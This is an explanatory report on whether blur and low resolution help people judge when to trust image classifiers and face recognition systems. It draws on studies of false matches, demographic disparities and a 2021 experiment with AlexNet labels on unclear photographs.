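# Whether poor image quality helps people judge when to trust an AI classifier

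## What a poor image can tell a user about a classifier

An image classifier is an AI system that labels a picture or predicts whether two pictures show the same person. In many uses, a person sees both the picture and the classifier's answer and makes the final decision. Suppose a volunteer sorting wildlife camera photographs opens one taken at dusk, in which the animal is a brown blur. The software has labelled it "fox" with a confidence score of 96%, which is its estimate of how likely the label is to be right. The volunteer can accept the label or type in another.

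Classifiers tend to make more mistakes on bad pictures, and the volunteer can see that this one is smeared, so some suspicion of the 96% seems sensible. But the smear also makes the volunteer's own judgment less reliable, because they can't see the animal properly. Researchers have studied choices much like this one, in one case with blurred photographs and AlexNet, an object classifier from 2012.

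### Quality, trust and reliance

Image quality here means how much usable information a picture holds for the task. Blur, noise, low resolution, cropping, bad light and anything covering the subject all reduce it. A sharp picture can still be poor if it lacks information the task needs. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, counts the angle of the head as a form of degradation, along with contrast, brightness, motion blur and resolution.

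Visibly poor image quality serves as a quality cue when a person takes it as a sign that the classifier may be wrong. Cue validity is how strongly the cue predicts the classifier's errors. The idea comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose "lens model" describes how people judge what they cannot observe from signs that they can. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI systems and point out that people also rely on signs with little or no validity, such as a well-known brand or a human-like manner. There is more reason to expect image quality to predict errors, but how well it does so has to be measured for each classifier and each kind of image damage.

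Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not have time to use it. Researchers who study classifiers usually define trust more narrowly, as a person's belief that the classifier will be right, and measure it with a rating. This narrower definition seems to lose little. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in Britain judged an AI system's readings of skin lesions, and their ratings of trust in a reading correlated at 0.87 with their estimates of its accuracy.

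Reliance is how often a person accepts the classifier's advice or changes their answer towards it. An observer can see it only when the person and the classifier disagree. If the volunteer already thought "fox", an observer can't tell from their accepting "fox" whether they relied on the classifier. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the person goes with the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from their own answer.

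Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the classifier's real accuracy. Overtrust is trust above what the accuracy warrants, and a person who acts on it by accepting wrong advice is over-relying. (Undertrust is the opposite fault, and it has costs too: good advice goes to waste.)

In face recognition, a false match occurs when the system treats two different people as the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it treats two images of one person as images of different people. The system computes a similarity score and compares it with a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches, and lowering it does the reverse. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a phone that opens for a stranger once in 10,000 attempts and fails to open for its owner once in 100,000. Other uses need a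 different balance. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) warns that mistaken identity can damage a person's civil liberties, which is a reason to keep false matches rare whenever the person in the photograph may not be in the database.

### The right amount of trust, and trust in the right places

A person's trust in a classifier can match its accuracy on average without helping them judge any particular picture. Suppose the wildlife software labels 82.5% of photographs correctly, and the volunteer believes that every label has an 82.5% chance of being right, whether the photograph is sharp or blurry. The volunteer then has no idea which labels to doubt.

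Lee and See called part of what is missing "resolution", meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, give the example of an assembly-line worker who doesn't lower their trust enough while a robot is making errors. More recent papers mostly use the term "discrimination", meaning the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

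A common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the AUC for people reading answers from three language models. The readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which the readers could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same kinds of question. The models' confidence therefore contained usable information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the readers.

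A reanalysis by Guo and colleagues shows how much this matters for decisions. They split the shortfall in people's performance into a part due to following the AI too often or too rarely, and a part due to following it on the wrong cases. In one experiment, people who answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help followed it more often than was ideal. Correcting that alone would have improved their performance by almost nothing, because nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

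Image quality could help users decide how much to trust a classifier on a particular image. A statement such as "this system is right 82.5% of the time" can correct only their overall level of trust, but blur varies from picture to picture, and users can see it without help from the software. Because of this variation, a single trust questionnaire at the end of an experiment is a poor way to detect whether people used the cue. In the skin-lesion study, each participant saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how well the AI did. The choice of set explained 6.4% of the variation in participants' case-by-case trust and 0.2% of the variation in their answers to a general questionnaire afterwards.

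### What poor quality changes

Poor image quality can change the classifier's accuracy, the person's own accuracy, and the person's ability to check the classifier. One can change without the others, and each requires a different response.

A poor image is most obviously a sign that the classifier is less likely to be right. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) found that, as expected, accuracy generally declined as the searched-for photograph got worse. Grother, who runs face recognition tests at NIST, puts "very poor quality" first in a short list of errors that remain in modern systems. If the classifier is right less often on poor pictures, a well-calibrated person should trust it less on them.

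But blur also makes images harder for people to classify. If people lose more accuracy than the classifier does, then on poor images the classifier is better than they are, perhaps by a wide margin, and they should rely on it more, even if they rightly trust it less. Trust concerns how good the classifier is, but reliance should depend on how good it is compared with the alternative, which for most users is judging the image themselves. Schlicker and colleagues make a related point about medical diagnosis, where a novice might reasonably accept a system that is right 85% of the time and an expert might require 95%.

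Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, object to designs that encourage people to doubt an AI whenever its confidence is low, because the person may be even less likely to be right. They estimated both chances for each case, basing the person's on how that person would have done on similar cases. In an experiment, 293 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Interfaces that compared the two estimates led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone. The benefit was largest where the AI was wrong.

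Checking a classifier's answer is a different skill from naming the object unaided. Someone who couldn't have named an animal may still see in a sharp photograph that "fox" is wrong because the animal has hooves. In a blurred photograph the hooves aren't visible, and the label itself may lead the person to see a fox's shape. Faces are even harder to check, because a false match tends to be a person who really does look similar, and blur first removes the fine detail that would distinguish the two. We should therefore expect less from human review of poor images, since the reviewer's approval adds little to the classifier's answer. This is not by itself a reason to rely on the classifier more or less.

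### An example with 200 photographs

An invented example shows how much the effects can differ. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 95 of 100 clear photographs and 70 of 100 poor ones, while a person working alone correctly labels 97 and 55 of the same sets. Here are four simple policies.

| Policy | Clear, right of 100 | Poor, right of 100 | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 95 | 70 | 165 |
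| Always decide alone | 97 | 55 | 152 |
| Use the AI only on poor images | 97 | 70 | 167 |
| Ignore the AI only on poor images | 95 | 55 | 150 |

First, the validity of the cue. The classifier makes 35 errors, and 30 of them (86%) fall on poor photographs. Of its 165 right answers, 70 (42%) do. Poor quality is therefore about twice as common among the errors as among the right answers, and this ratio,

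$$\frac{30/35}{70/165} \approx 2.0,$$

is the likelihood ratio of the cue. Before looking at the picture, the odds of an error are 35 to 165, which is a 17.5% chance. Multiply those odds by the ratio and they become 30 to 70, a 30% chance. As a way of telling right labels from wrong ones, "is the picture clear?" has an AUC of about 0.72 (counting ties as half), well above what the readers of language-model answers managed.

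So image quality is a decent cue, and a person who trusts the classifier less on poor photographs is right to do so. But if they respond by ignoring the classifier on those photographs, they end up with 150, the worst total in the table and worse than if they had never had the software.

The reason is that the classifier is wrong on 30% of poor photographs and the person is wrong on 45%, as the middle of the table shows. Poor quality shows that the classifier is less accurate than usual, but the person needs to know whether they would do better themselves. Cue validity doesn't measure this, since it depends only on the classifier's record. If the person got 80 of the poor photographs right instead of 55, the likelihood ratio would still be 2, but ignoring the classifier on poor images would yield 175 correct answers, compared with 165 for always following it.

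In the multiple-choice part of their experiments, Steyvers and colleagues found that people gave the language model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where people overrode the model, it had been right 39% of the time, compared with roughly 50% overall, so they tended to reject its weaker answers. But their own answers to those questions were right only 33% of the time.

The best policy in the table beats always following the AI by only two photographs, both from the clear set. To do much better, a person would have to tell good labels from bad ones within the poor set, and knowing that a photograph is poor doesn't help with that. The possible gain depends on whether the person and the classifier make the same mistakes. If the person is right only where the classifier is also right, no policy can get more than 70 of the 100 poor photographs right. If they are never wrong about the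 same photograph, someone who always knew which of them to believe could get all 100 right.

In the example, the person and the classifier are both right on at least 92 of the 100 clear photographs, so they disagree on at most 8. They disagree on at least 15 of the 100 poor ones, and possibly as many as 75. A volunteer who never looked at the classifier's labels would therefore match at least 92% of them on clear photographs and at most 85% on poor ones. An experimenter who counted each match as accepting the advice could wrongly conclude that the volunteer was responding to image quality. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter needs the volunteer's own answer from before they saw the advice, or a comparison group that got no advice.

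Counts of over-reliance can also mislead. Someone who follows the classifier on every poor photograph accepts 30 wrong labels, but this is still the best of the simple policies for those photographs. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter count, which includes only cases where the person first had the right answer and gave it up. That count would be between 0 and 30 here, depending on how much the person's mistakes overlap with the classifier's. Whatever the overlap, the person changes a wrong answer to a right one on 15 more photographs than the reverse. The number of wrong labels accepted cannot show that anyone relied too much unless we also know what the person would have done otherwise.

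### Getting a better picture, or leaving the question open

All four policies require an answer from the original picture, but the person can often retake it. If new pictures turned all 100 poor photographs into clear ones, the person in the example could expect 194 right out of 200. If retaking worked only half the time, and the person followed the classifier on the rest, the total would still be about 180. No rule that uses image quality alone to weigh the classifier's answers on the original pictures gains nearly as much.

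According to NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*, a low quality score can trigger the collection of a new image or a switch to another means of identification. NIST grades the software that produces these scores by how well it predicts recognition failures. Its predictions are imperfect. Scoring a good image as poor wastes time and money, while failing to flag a poor one allows a recognition error later.

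If nobody can retake the picture because the fox has gone, the person may still be able to leave it unlabelled. Whether they should depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −*c* and no answer 0, following the classifier on a poor photograph scores 0.7 − 0.3*c* on average. That is below zero when a mistake does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A mislabelled fox probably doesn't do that much harm, but a false match in a criminal investigation easily could.

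Leaving every poor photograph in the example unlabelled cuts the classifier's error rate from 17.5% to 5%, but it also discards 70 of the 165 correct labels. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for language models, where reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers.

### What to ask of each case

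A quality cue can fail in several ways. It may be a poor predictor of whether the classifier is right. It may be a good predictor, but users may have no way to learn this, for instance because nobody tells them which labels were wrong. Or users may learn it and adjust their trust, but decide no better than before. Steyvers and colleagues found this with language models. When they matched the wording of the models' explanations to the models' confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own final answers were no more accurate.

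For each experiment or working system, we therefore need to ask whether image quality predicted the classifier's errors, whether users could find that out, and whether their decisions improved.

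## How blur and low resolution change the errors of machines and people

A poor picture is a valid warning of some face recognition mistakes but not others. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Maria Cuellar, Hon Kiu (James) To and Arush Mehrotra found that bad pictures made a system miss people it should have recognised, but false matches were most common when pictures were good.

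### A search with degraded faces

Cuellar and colleagues needed images of the same faces at many angles and levels of degradation, which are hard to get from real people. They used a program called StyleGAN3 to generate 50,000 realistic faces of people who don't exist, and a second program, FairFace, to label each face by race and gender. They drew 167 of these faces, in roughly the proportions of the US population, as a database. They then drew 167 faces to search for, of which 83 were in the database and 84 were not. They ran the simulation 256 times.

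Before each search, the researchers degraded the picture in one of five ways: changing its contrast, raising its brightness, blurring it sideways to imitate motion, turning the head, or shrinking the picture to as little as 1% of its original scale and enlarging it again. They never combined these changes, although real security-camera stills often have several kinds of damage.

The recognition model was ArcFace, which is open-source and widely used. It measured how far the searched face was from each of the 167 faces in the database, and the system returned every face within a fixed distance. A search could therefore return several candidates or none.

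False non-matches rose as quality fell, most of all with blur and low resolution. False matches peaked near the original quality and became rarer as the damage increased. Even at their peak they were about 20 times less frequent than false non-matches at theirs. There were exceptions: very low contrast or very high brightness could produce many false matches. (The paper's discussion section states that both kinds of error increase with degradation, but its own results contradict this.)

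The fixed cut-off explains much of the pattern. Damage removes the detail that makes two pictures of one person resemble each other, so true matches fall outside the cut-off. Cuellar and colleagues think it also removes accidental resemblances between strangers, so that false matches drop out too. False matches peaked when the picture looked ideal, which is also when they say investigators are least likely to question a result, though they didn't test any investigators.

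False matches tended to be more common for Black people, especially Black women, and white men often had the fewest. False non-matches were generally more common for Asian and Black women. As the pictures got worse, the gaps between groups narrowed for false matches but widened for false non-matches.

### What a poor picture implies about a match

This kind of false match rate counts errors per search, but someone reviewing a result already knows whether the system returned a match and wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. If image damage reduces both true and false matches, false matches can become rarer without becoming a smaller share of all matches.

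Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, searched databases of real mugshots of Black men, using clear pictures and degraded copies. When they kept the threshold fixed at the level set on clear pictures, recognition of people who were in the database eventually fell below 2%, while the system still rejected nearly everyone who wasn't. The result for false non-matches agrees with the synthetic experiment, and there was no surge in false matches.

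They also tried a rule that needs no threshold. Ten separately trained copies of a face matcher search the database, and the system declares a match only if all ten rank the same person first. The table gives the results for a database of 12,926 men with one photograph each. The last two columns are calculated from the other two, assuming that half the searches are for people in the database.

| Picture searched | People in the database matched | People not in it matched | Share of "match" answers that are wrong | Share of "no match" answers that are wrong |
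|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 5.7% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 78.1% | 3.6% | 4% | 19% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 27.7% | 1.9% | 6–9% | 42% |

At the lowest resolution, the system falsely matched a third as many people from outside the database as it did with clear pictures, yet a match was slightly less likely to be correct. (The range of 6–9% allows for a few searches in which the person was in the database but the system named someone else.) A "no match" was almost always right with clear pictures but wrong about two times in five at the lowest resolution. With this system, then, a poor picture is a strong reason to doubt a "no match" but a weak reason to doubt a match. The reliability of a match depends more on how many of the people searched for are in the database than on picture quality. If only one in ten were, between 29% and 40% of matches would be false, depending on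 quality.

When a system must always name somebody, every failure to recognise a person in its database becomes a false match, so poor image quality is a valid warning about matches too. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) searched only for people who were in the database and took the top-ranked face each time, whatever its score. Blur lowered the right person's score but barely changed strangers' scores, so in some searches a stranger ranked first. With ArcFace and faces reduced to 28 × 28 pixels, this happened in more than 10% of searches for women.

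Loosening the threshold to recover lost matches carries a similar risk. When Pangelinan and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each kind of picture, which isn't possible in practice, the system recovered many people whom the fixed threshold had missed. But under severe degradation, it gave the wrong name to 16% to 34% of the people in the database whom it accepted. Users therefore can't tell what a blurred picture implies unless they know how the system decides when to return a match. They also can't assume that a threshold chosen in testing will still give the same balance of errors. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) warns that thresholds often fail to carry over from one collection of pictures to another.

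### Whether the synthetic faces distort the result

Generated faces may resemble one another more than real faces do, which would inflate false matches. Cuellar and colleagues generated theirs with a setting that pulls each face somewhat towards an average one. Only about 5% of their usable faces were Black, so the database samples came from a much smaller pool of Black faces than of white ones.

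The best check on this is Geradts (2026), *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, a study from the Netherlands Forensic Institute. It tested eight face recognition systems on 4,991 synthetic people and compared the results with those for real faces. The image generator made some groups too uniform. Screening removed 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. Groups with more uniform faces also had more false matches. Using a second generator roughly halved the measured bias, but real photographs confirmed its direction, with white faces having by far the fewest false matches. The group differences that Cuellar and colleagues found are therefore probably in the right direction, but StyleGAN3 may account for much of their size.

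The two experiments seem to disagree about how image quality affects gaps in false matches between groups. In Geradts's tests, the groups hardly differed on passport photographs but differed widely on security-camera stills and video. Cuellar and colleagues saw the gaps shrink as quality fell. The way they set their thresholds probably explains much of the difference. Geradts reset the threshold for each type of picture so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people gave a match. Cuellar and colleagues kept theirs fixed, so every group had fewer false matches on bad pictures. An agency that loosens its threshold to cope with poor footage should expect results closer to Geradts's.

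Cuellar and colleagues also departed from practice by making their system process pictures in which it couldn't find a face, which probably raised its error rates. At its default setting, the commercial system that Geradts tested found no face in 22% of the images, mostly camera stills and video in which the face was small. Real users may therefore get no answer for some of the worst pictures.

### People comparing faces at low resolution

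When a face search returns a candidate, a person is supposed to check the match. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) measured how well people compare faces as resolution falls. Their 100 participants were students and university employees with no training in the task. Each saw the same 320 pairs of mugshots, half showing the same man twice and half showing two different men. One picture in each pair was sharp, and the researchers had shrunk the other until the pupils were between 30 and 5 pixels apart, then enlarged it to match the size of the first.

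To imitate the candidates that a search returns, the researchers chose pairs that were hard to judge. They used ArcFace to select pairs of pictures that showed different men but had high similarity scores, and pairs that showed the same man but had low ones. Participants had up to 15 seconds to answer "No", "Probably Not", "Unsure", "Probably Yes" or "Yes". ArcFace then judged the same pairs, using a fixed threshold.

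| Pixels between the eyes | People's accuracy | People's certainty | ArcFace's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

In Merino and colleagues' study, a score below 50% doesn't by itself mean that the pictures misled people. The paper describes 50.7% as chance and 35.9% as below chance, taking 50% as the score expected from guessing. But participants had five buttons, and "Unsure" was never correct. Someone pressing buttons at random would have scored 40%, and someone who was unsure every time and said so would have scored zero.

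The certainty figures limit how many answers could have been "Unsure". They count a "Yes" or "No" as 1, a "Probably" as a half and an "Unsure" as 0, so a certainty of 70.7% means that at most 29.3% of answers were "Unsure". People at 5 pixels were therefore right in at most 51% of their other answers, which means they had no useful ability left. At 10 pixels the same calculation gives a range of 51% to 66%, so people may still have been doing somewhat better than guessing.

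The 70.7% certainty score counts each "Probably" as half, so it doesn't mean people believed 70.7% of their answers were right, and subtracting accuracy from it doesn't measure overconfidence. The trend is still informative, because accuracy fell by more than 15 points between 30 and 10 pixels while certainty fell by about 2. People also answered faster at 5 pixels than at 30 (about 4.5 seconds compared with 5.8), and they mostly didn't choose "Unsure" even though it was an option.

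Training may help people notice when an image lacks detail, but it doesn't restore that detail. In an earlier test by Norell and colleagues, summarised by Merino and colleagues, 17 forensic experts were right on 94–99% of the best pictures and only 45–54% of the worst. Their certainty closely followed image quality.

ArcFace's accuracy barely fell as the distance between the eyes shrank from 30 to 10 pixels, then dropped sharply below that. Most people already find a face hopeless to identify at 10 pixels, so someone who judged the machine by their own difficulty would have doubted it far too early. On these pairs, they would have done best to follow it at 10 pixels and answer "Unsure" at 5. The image doesn't show where the sharp drop begins, and that point will differ between systems, so someone has to measure it for each one.

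The collapse included many false matches. At 5 pixels ArcFace matched 21 of the 32 pairs of different men, compared with 2 at 30 pixels. Cuellar and colleagues found the opposite, as did Pangelinan and colleagues when they used a fixed threshold on faces with about 5 pixels between the eyes. The selection of look-alikes may partly explain the difference, since only a general resemblance remained at that resolution, and in these pairs it was often misleading. Thirty-two pairs is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee few false matches on bad pictures.

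### Objects that are hard for people and for machines

Object classification usually has no "no match" answer, so the question is simply whether the pictures that people find hard are also the ones that classifiers get wrong. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared 13 classifiers with human labellers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats, trucks and ships. The human labels were about 82% correct, and the classifiers' labels were between 84.5% and 90% correct.

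Both people and classifiers did worse on pictures that took people a long time or that people disagreed about. But when the researchers sorted the pictures by the classifiers' confidence, the classifiers' accuracy changed about nine times as steeply as people's. A picture that looks hard to people is therefore a fair warning that the classifier may be wrong, but the classifier also makes many of its mistakes on pictures that people find no harder than usual.

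People and classifiers often make different mistakes, so combining their judgments can improve accuracy. One classifier was right on 85% of the pictures and one set of human labels on 82%, but at least one of the two was right on nearly 96%. When the same classifier was paired with a second classifier that was 90% accurate, at least one was right on only 92%, because classifiers tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Liu and colleagues improved accuracy with a simple rule that used the human label whenever the classifier's confidence was low. However, their classifiers were not strong and were trained on human labels with many errors, so they may have learned some of their trouble with "hard" pictures from people.

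Stronger models have weakened the link further. Researchers used to test classifiers on blurred and noisy pictures because the classifiers had never seen any in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models now learn from huge collections of web images in which blur and compression damage are common. So they invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it in stickers, and tested 58 vision models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on them. Nineteen people did the same task in a laboratory, sorting images into 16 categories.

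On three of the distortions, the best model and the best person performed about equally, though people beat every model on the most severe version of the one that broke the picture into bent vertical lines. On the other three, including the stickers, the best model was far ahead. The comparison slightly favors the models, since people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds. Still, a person who can't find the bird under the stickers has no good reason to assume that the model can't find it either.

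Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed human and model answers to distorted pictures, grouping the distortions by how much they hurt human accuracy. Models usually beat people on clear or slightly damaged pictures, but people often beat the models under heavy blur. Most of the models were ordinary image classifiers, and none was a current chatbot. Even where people and models were similarly accurate, people shared more mistakes with one another than with any model.

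In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three small chatbots that accept images lost between 12 and 28 percentage points of accuracy under the strongest blur. Yet on many questions their answers stayed the same at every level of blur, and the accuracy of those answers stayed about the same too. The models evidently weren't using the fine detail in those pictures.

The model may also receive a different picture from the one on the screen. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) includes three models whose software first shrinks every image to 336 or 224 pixels a side. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which removes most of the blur or noise that a person sees at full size. It can also destroy small details that a person can see clearly. Similarly, according to *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026), how good a picture of a face looks often differs from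 how usable it is for face recognition.

The newest models also lose accuracy on degraded images. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested models including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on tasks such as reading text and charts from such images. For every kind of damage, the average accuracy loss among the other models predicted a given model's loss well, and nearly always better than the model's own forecast did. A user who has learned where one model starts to fail on blurred text can therefore apply some of that knowledge to another model. This is probably a sounder basis for trust than whether the text looks legible to a person.

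### Errors on clear pictures

Some errors have nothing to do with image quality. If a raccoon dog walks past the wildlife camera in full daylight and the software has no label for it, the software must use one of the labels it has, and may well use "fox". Any label it assigns will be wrong, even though the photograph is sharp. Similarly, if a person isn't in a face-search database, any match is false, and inspecting the photograph won't reveal that the person is missing.

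Models that can produce any label also get clear photographs wrong when they lack the knowledge to identify the subject. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) tries to separate these errors from those caused by poor image quality, using two existing collections of photographs, one of them of plants and animals. The collections had too few naturally poor photographs to study the second kind of error, so the researchers had to blur and compress good ones.

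Other tasks are easy for people and hard for models even when the image is perfectly clear. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on puzzles such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. These puzzles aren't classification, and newer models may do better, but they show that how easy a person finds a picture can be a poor guide to how well a model will handle it. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) also found a weak link on a subtler task, spotting AI-made images. The four models' errors correlated strongly with each other's (0.66 to 0.84) but much less with people's (0.26 to 0.34).

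With look-alikes, a person is likely to make the same mistake as the machine. Geradts generated pairs of synthetic "twins" by giving an image generator the same written description twice, then compared their passport-style photographs. The systems classified 47% to 66% of these pairs as the same person. A human checker would have had no blur as a warning and would have seen two clear photographs of what looked like one face.

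## An experiment with blurred photographs and an object classifier

Unlike the experiments in the previous section, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, showed people a classifier's answer to a blurred picture and asked whether they believed it. The pictures were ordinary photographs of animals, vehicles, food and household objects. The classifier was AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, so we can't learn much from its mistakes about the classifiers people use today. But the experiment is useful evidence of how well people can check a label when they can't see the picture properly.

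### The task

Seventy-four people, mostly university students, each worked through 160 photographs. The researchers took the pictures from Open Images, a public collection of labeled pictures, and counted AlexNet's label as correct when it matched the existing one. They chose the pictures so that AlexNet labeled exactly half of them correctly. They made half of the pictures "unclear" by cropping them to show only part of the subject and then blurring them. Because every unclear picture was both cropped and blurred, the experiment can't separate the effects of cropping and blur. Each participant saw 40 clear pictures with correct labels, 40 clear pictures with incorrect labels, and 40 unclear pictures of each type.

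For each picture, participants rated how familiar its contents were before they saw AlexNet's label. They then saw the label and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately it described the picture and how much they trusted the classifier. Finally, they kept the label or typed a different one. Participants who thought the label was wrong but couldn't name the object could type "No" or "Don't Know".

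The researchers asked participants to base the accuracy rating on the current picture, but the trust rating on their whole experience with the classifier so far. Participants apparently based their trust ratings on the current label instead. Correct and incorrect labels arrived in random order, so trust based on the whole experience should have changed slowly, but average trust on clear pictures was 48 points higher after a correct label than after an incorrect one. This makes the ratings more useful here, because only case-by-case trust can respond to the quality of each image. But participants gave these ratings after comparing the label with the picture, so the ratings don't show whether people expected the classifier to fail.

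Participants' trust still did not always match whether they accepted a label. When AlexNet labelled a rowboat as a speedboat, most participants rejected the label, but their trust stayed fairly high. They seem to have treated the error as a near miss.

### What happened when people couldn't see the object

| Label and picture | Trust (0–100) | Labels accepted | Rated accuracy of label (0–100) | Familiarity of picture (0–100) |
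|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clear | 72.07 | 86.89% | 92.19 | 92.89 |
| Correct, unclear | 51.25 | 60.20% | 59.30 | 41.30 |
| Incorrect, unclear | 36.12 | 31.29% | 34.46 | 29.89 |
| Incorrect, clear | 23.62 | 6.62% | 10.32 | 92.31 |

On clear pictures, participants accepted 87% of the correct labels and 7% of the incorrect ones, a gap of about 80 points. On unclear pictures, the gap was 29 points. Average acceptance was 46.8% on clear pictures and 45.7% on unclear ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

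When the photographs were blurred, participants accepted fewer correct labels and almost five times as many incorrect ones. Their trust fell by 21 points for correct labels and rose by 12 or 13 points for incorrect ones. If they had mainly treated poor image quality as a warning about the classifier, they would have accepted fewer labels of both kinds.

Average trust fell slightly on unclear pictures, from 47.8 to 43.7, a significant difference. Participants may have been mildly suspicious of any label on an unclear picture. But their accuracy ratings also fell by about 4 points on average, so they may simply have thought slightly more of the labels were wrong.

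Half of AlexNet's labels were right, but participants were worse at telling which ones when the pictures were unclear. Of the labels they accepted, 93% were right for clear pictures but only 66% for unclear ones. Of the labels they rejected, 12% were right for clear pictures and 37% for unclear ones. An organisation that relied on human review to catch AlexNet's mistakes would have missed many more of them on unclear pictures, even though its reviewers rejected labels about as often.

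We don't know whether participants' own answers were better than the labels they rejected. On unclear pictures, their replacements would have improved the final set of labels only if more than 37% of them were right, and an answer of "Don't Know" was never right. Ingram and colleagues don't report how accurate the replacements were, and it can't be calculated from the public dataset. According to Ingram and Pollick's *Calibrating Trust Towards An Autonomous Image Classifier Dataset Overview*, the dataset records whether a participant replaced the label but not what they typed instead.

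Accepting a label also doesn't show that a participant relied on it, because participants didn't give their own answer before seeing AlexNet's. On clear pictures, most would probably have chosen the same label anyway. Some people must have used the label to work out what was in the unclear pictures, but the experiment can't show how many.

### Whether participants trusted the classifier too much

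For a participant who had no idea what the picture showed, keeping the classifier's label was the best choice, because the classifier was right half the time and there was no penalty for a wrong label. Accepting 31% of the incorrect labels may therefore not have been over-reliance.

The trust ratings can be defended in a similar way. A person who can't tell whether a label is right should trust it about as much as the classifier's record warrants, which here meant a rating of 50. Participants' ratings moved towards the middle of the scale on unclear pictures. Their average over the whole experiment was 45.8, close to the classifier's real accuracy, so by this measure their overall level of trust was about right. However, they lost the ability to tell which labels deserved trust when the pictures were unclear.

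Part of the result may come from how the ratings were collected. The sliders reset to 50 before each picture, and participants had to use all of them before moving on. Someone who was unsure, or tired after 100 pictures, could have moved the trust slider slightly and carried on. This would also produce ratings near the middle, and we can't use the averages to tell the two explanations apart.

### Why the experiment can't show whether people learn the cue

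Participants saw 80 correct labels and 80 incorrect ones, and half of each were on unclear pictures. The likelihood ratio of poor quality as a sign of error was therefore

$$\frac{40/80}{40/80} = 1,$$

compared with 2 in the invented example with 200 photographs. A ratio of 1 means that the cue carries no information. Knowing that a picture was unclear left the chance of an error at exactly 50%.

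This design was sensible because Ingram and colleagues wanted to know how people respond to correct and incorrect labels when the labels are hard to check, and for that they needed equal numbers of each. But it gave participants no valid quality cue to learn. Anyone who trusted AlexNet less because a picture was blurred was making a mistake in this experiment, although the same habit might have worked well elsewhere. The small drop in average trust therefore doesn't show whether participants succeeded or failed at using the cue.

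The classifier may not have received the blurred pictures. In *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, Ingram (2023) describes cropping the unclear images and then adding the blur "when displayed to participants". This suggests that AlexNet labelled a sharp version, perhaps after cropping, but Ingram doesn't say so outright and elsewhere describes the classifier as processing low-quality images. If AlexNet did receive the sharp version, it had more visual detail than the participants who were judging it.

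They had little reason to suspect this. Ingram's information sheet for participants, *Calibrating Trust Towards an Autonomous Image Classifier*, explains that AlexNet can interpret and label images by itself. It doesn't mention blur, how often AlexNet makes mistakes, or any connection between the two. Most people would probably assume that the classifier was working from the picture on the screen.

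Participants also weren't told the right answers. They could judge for themselves whether the label on a clear picture was right, but often couldn't with an unclear one, so they would have struggled to notice even if AlexNet had made more mistakes on unclear pictures. On average, they rated the labels as 51% accurate on clear pictures and 47% accurate on unclear ones, so the accuracy they perceived gave them almost no sign that the classifier had trouble with blur.

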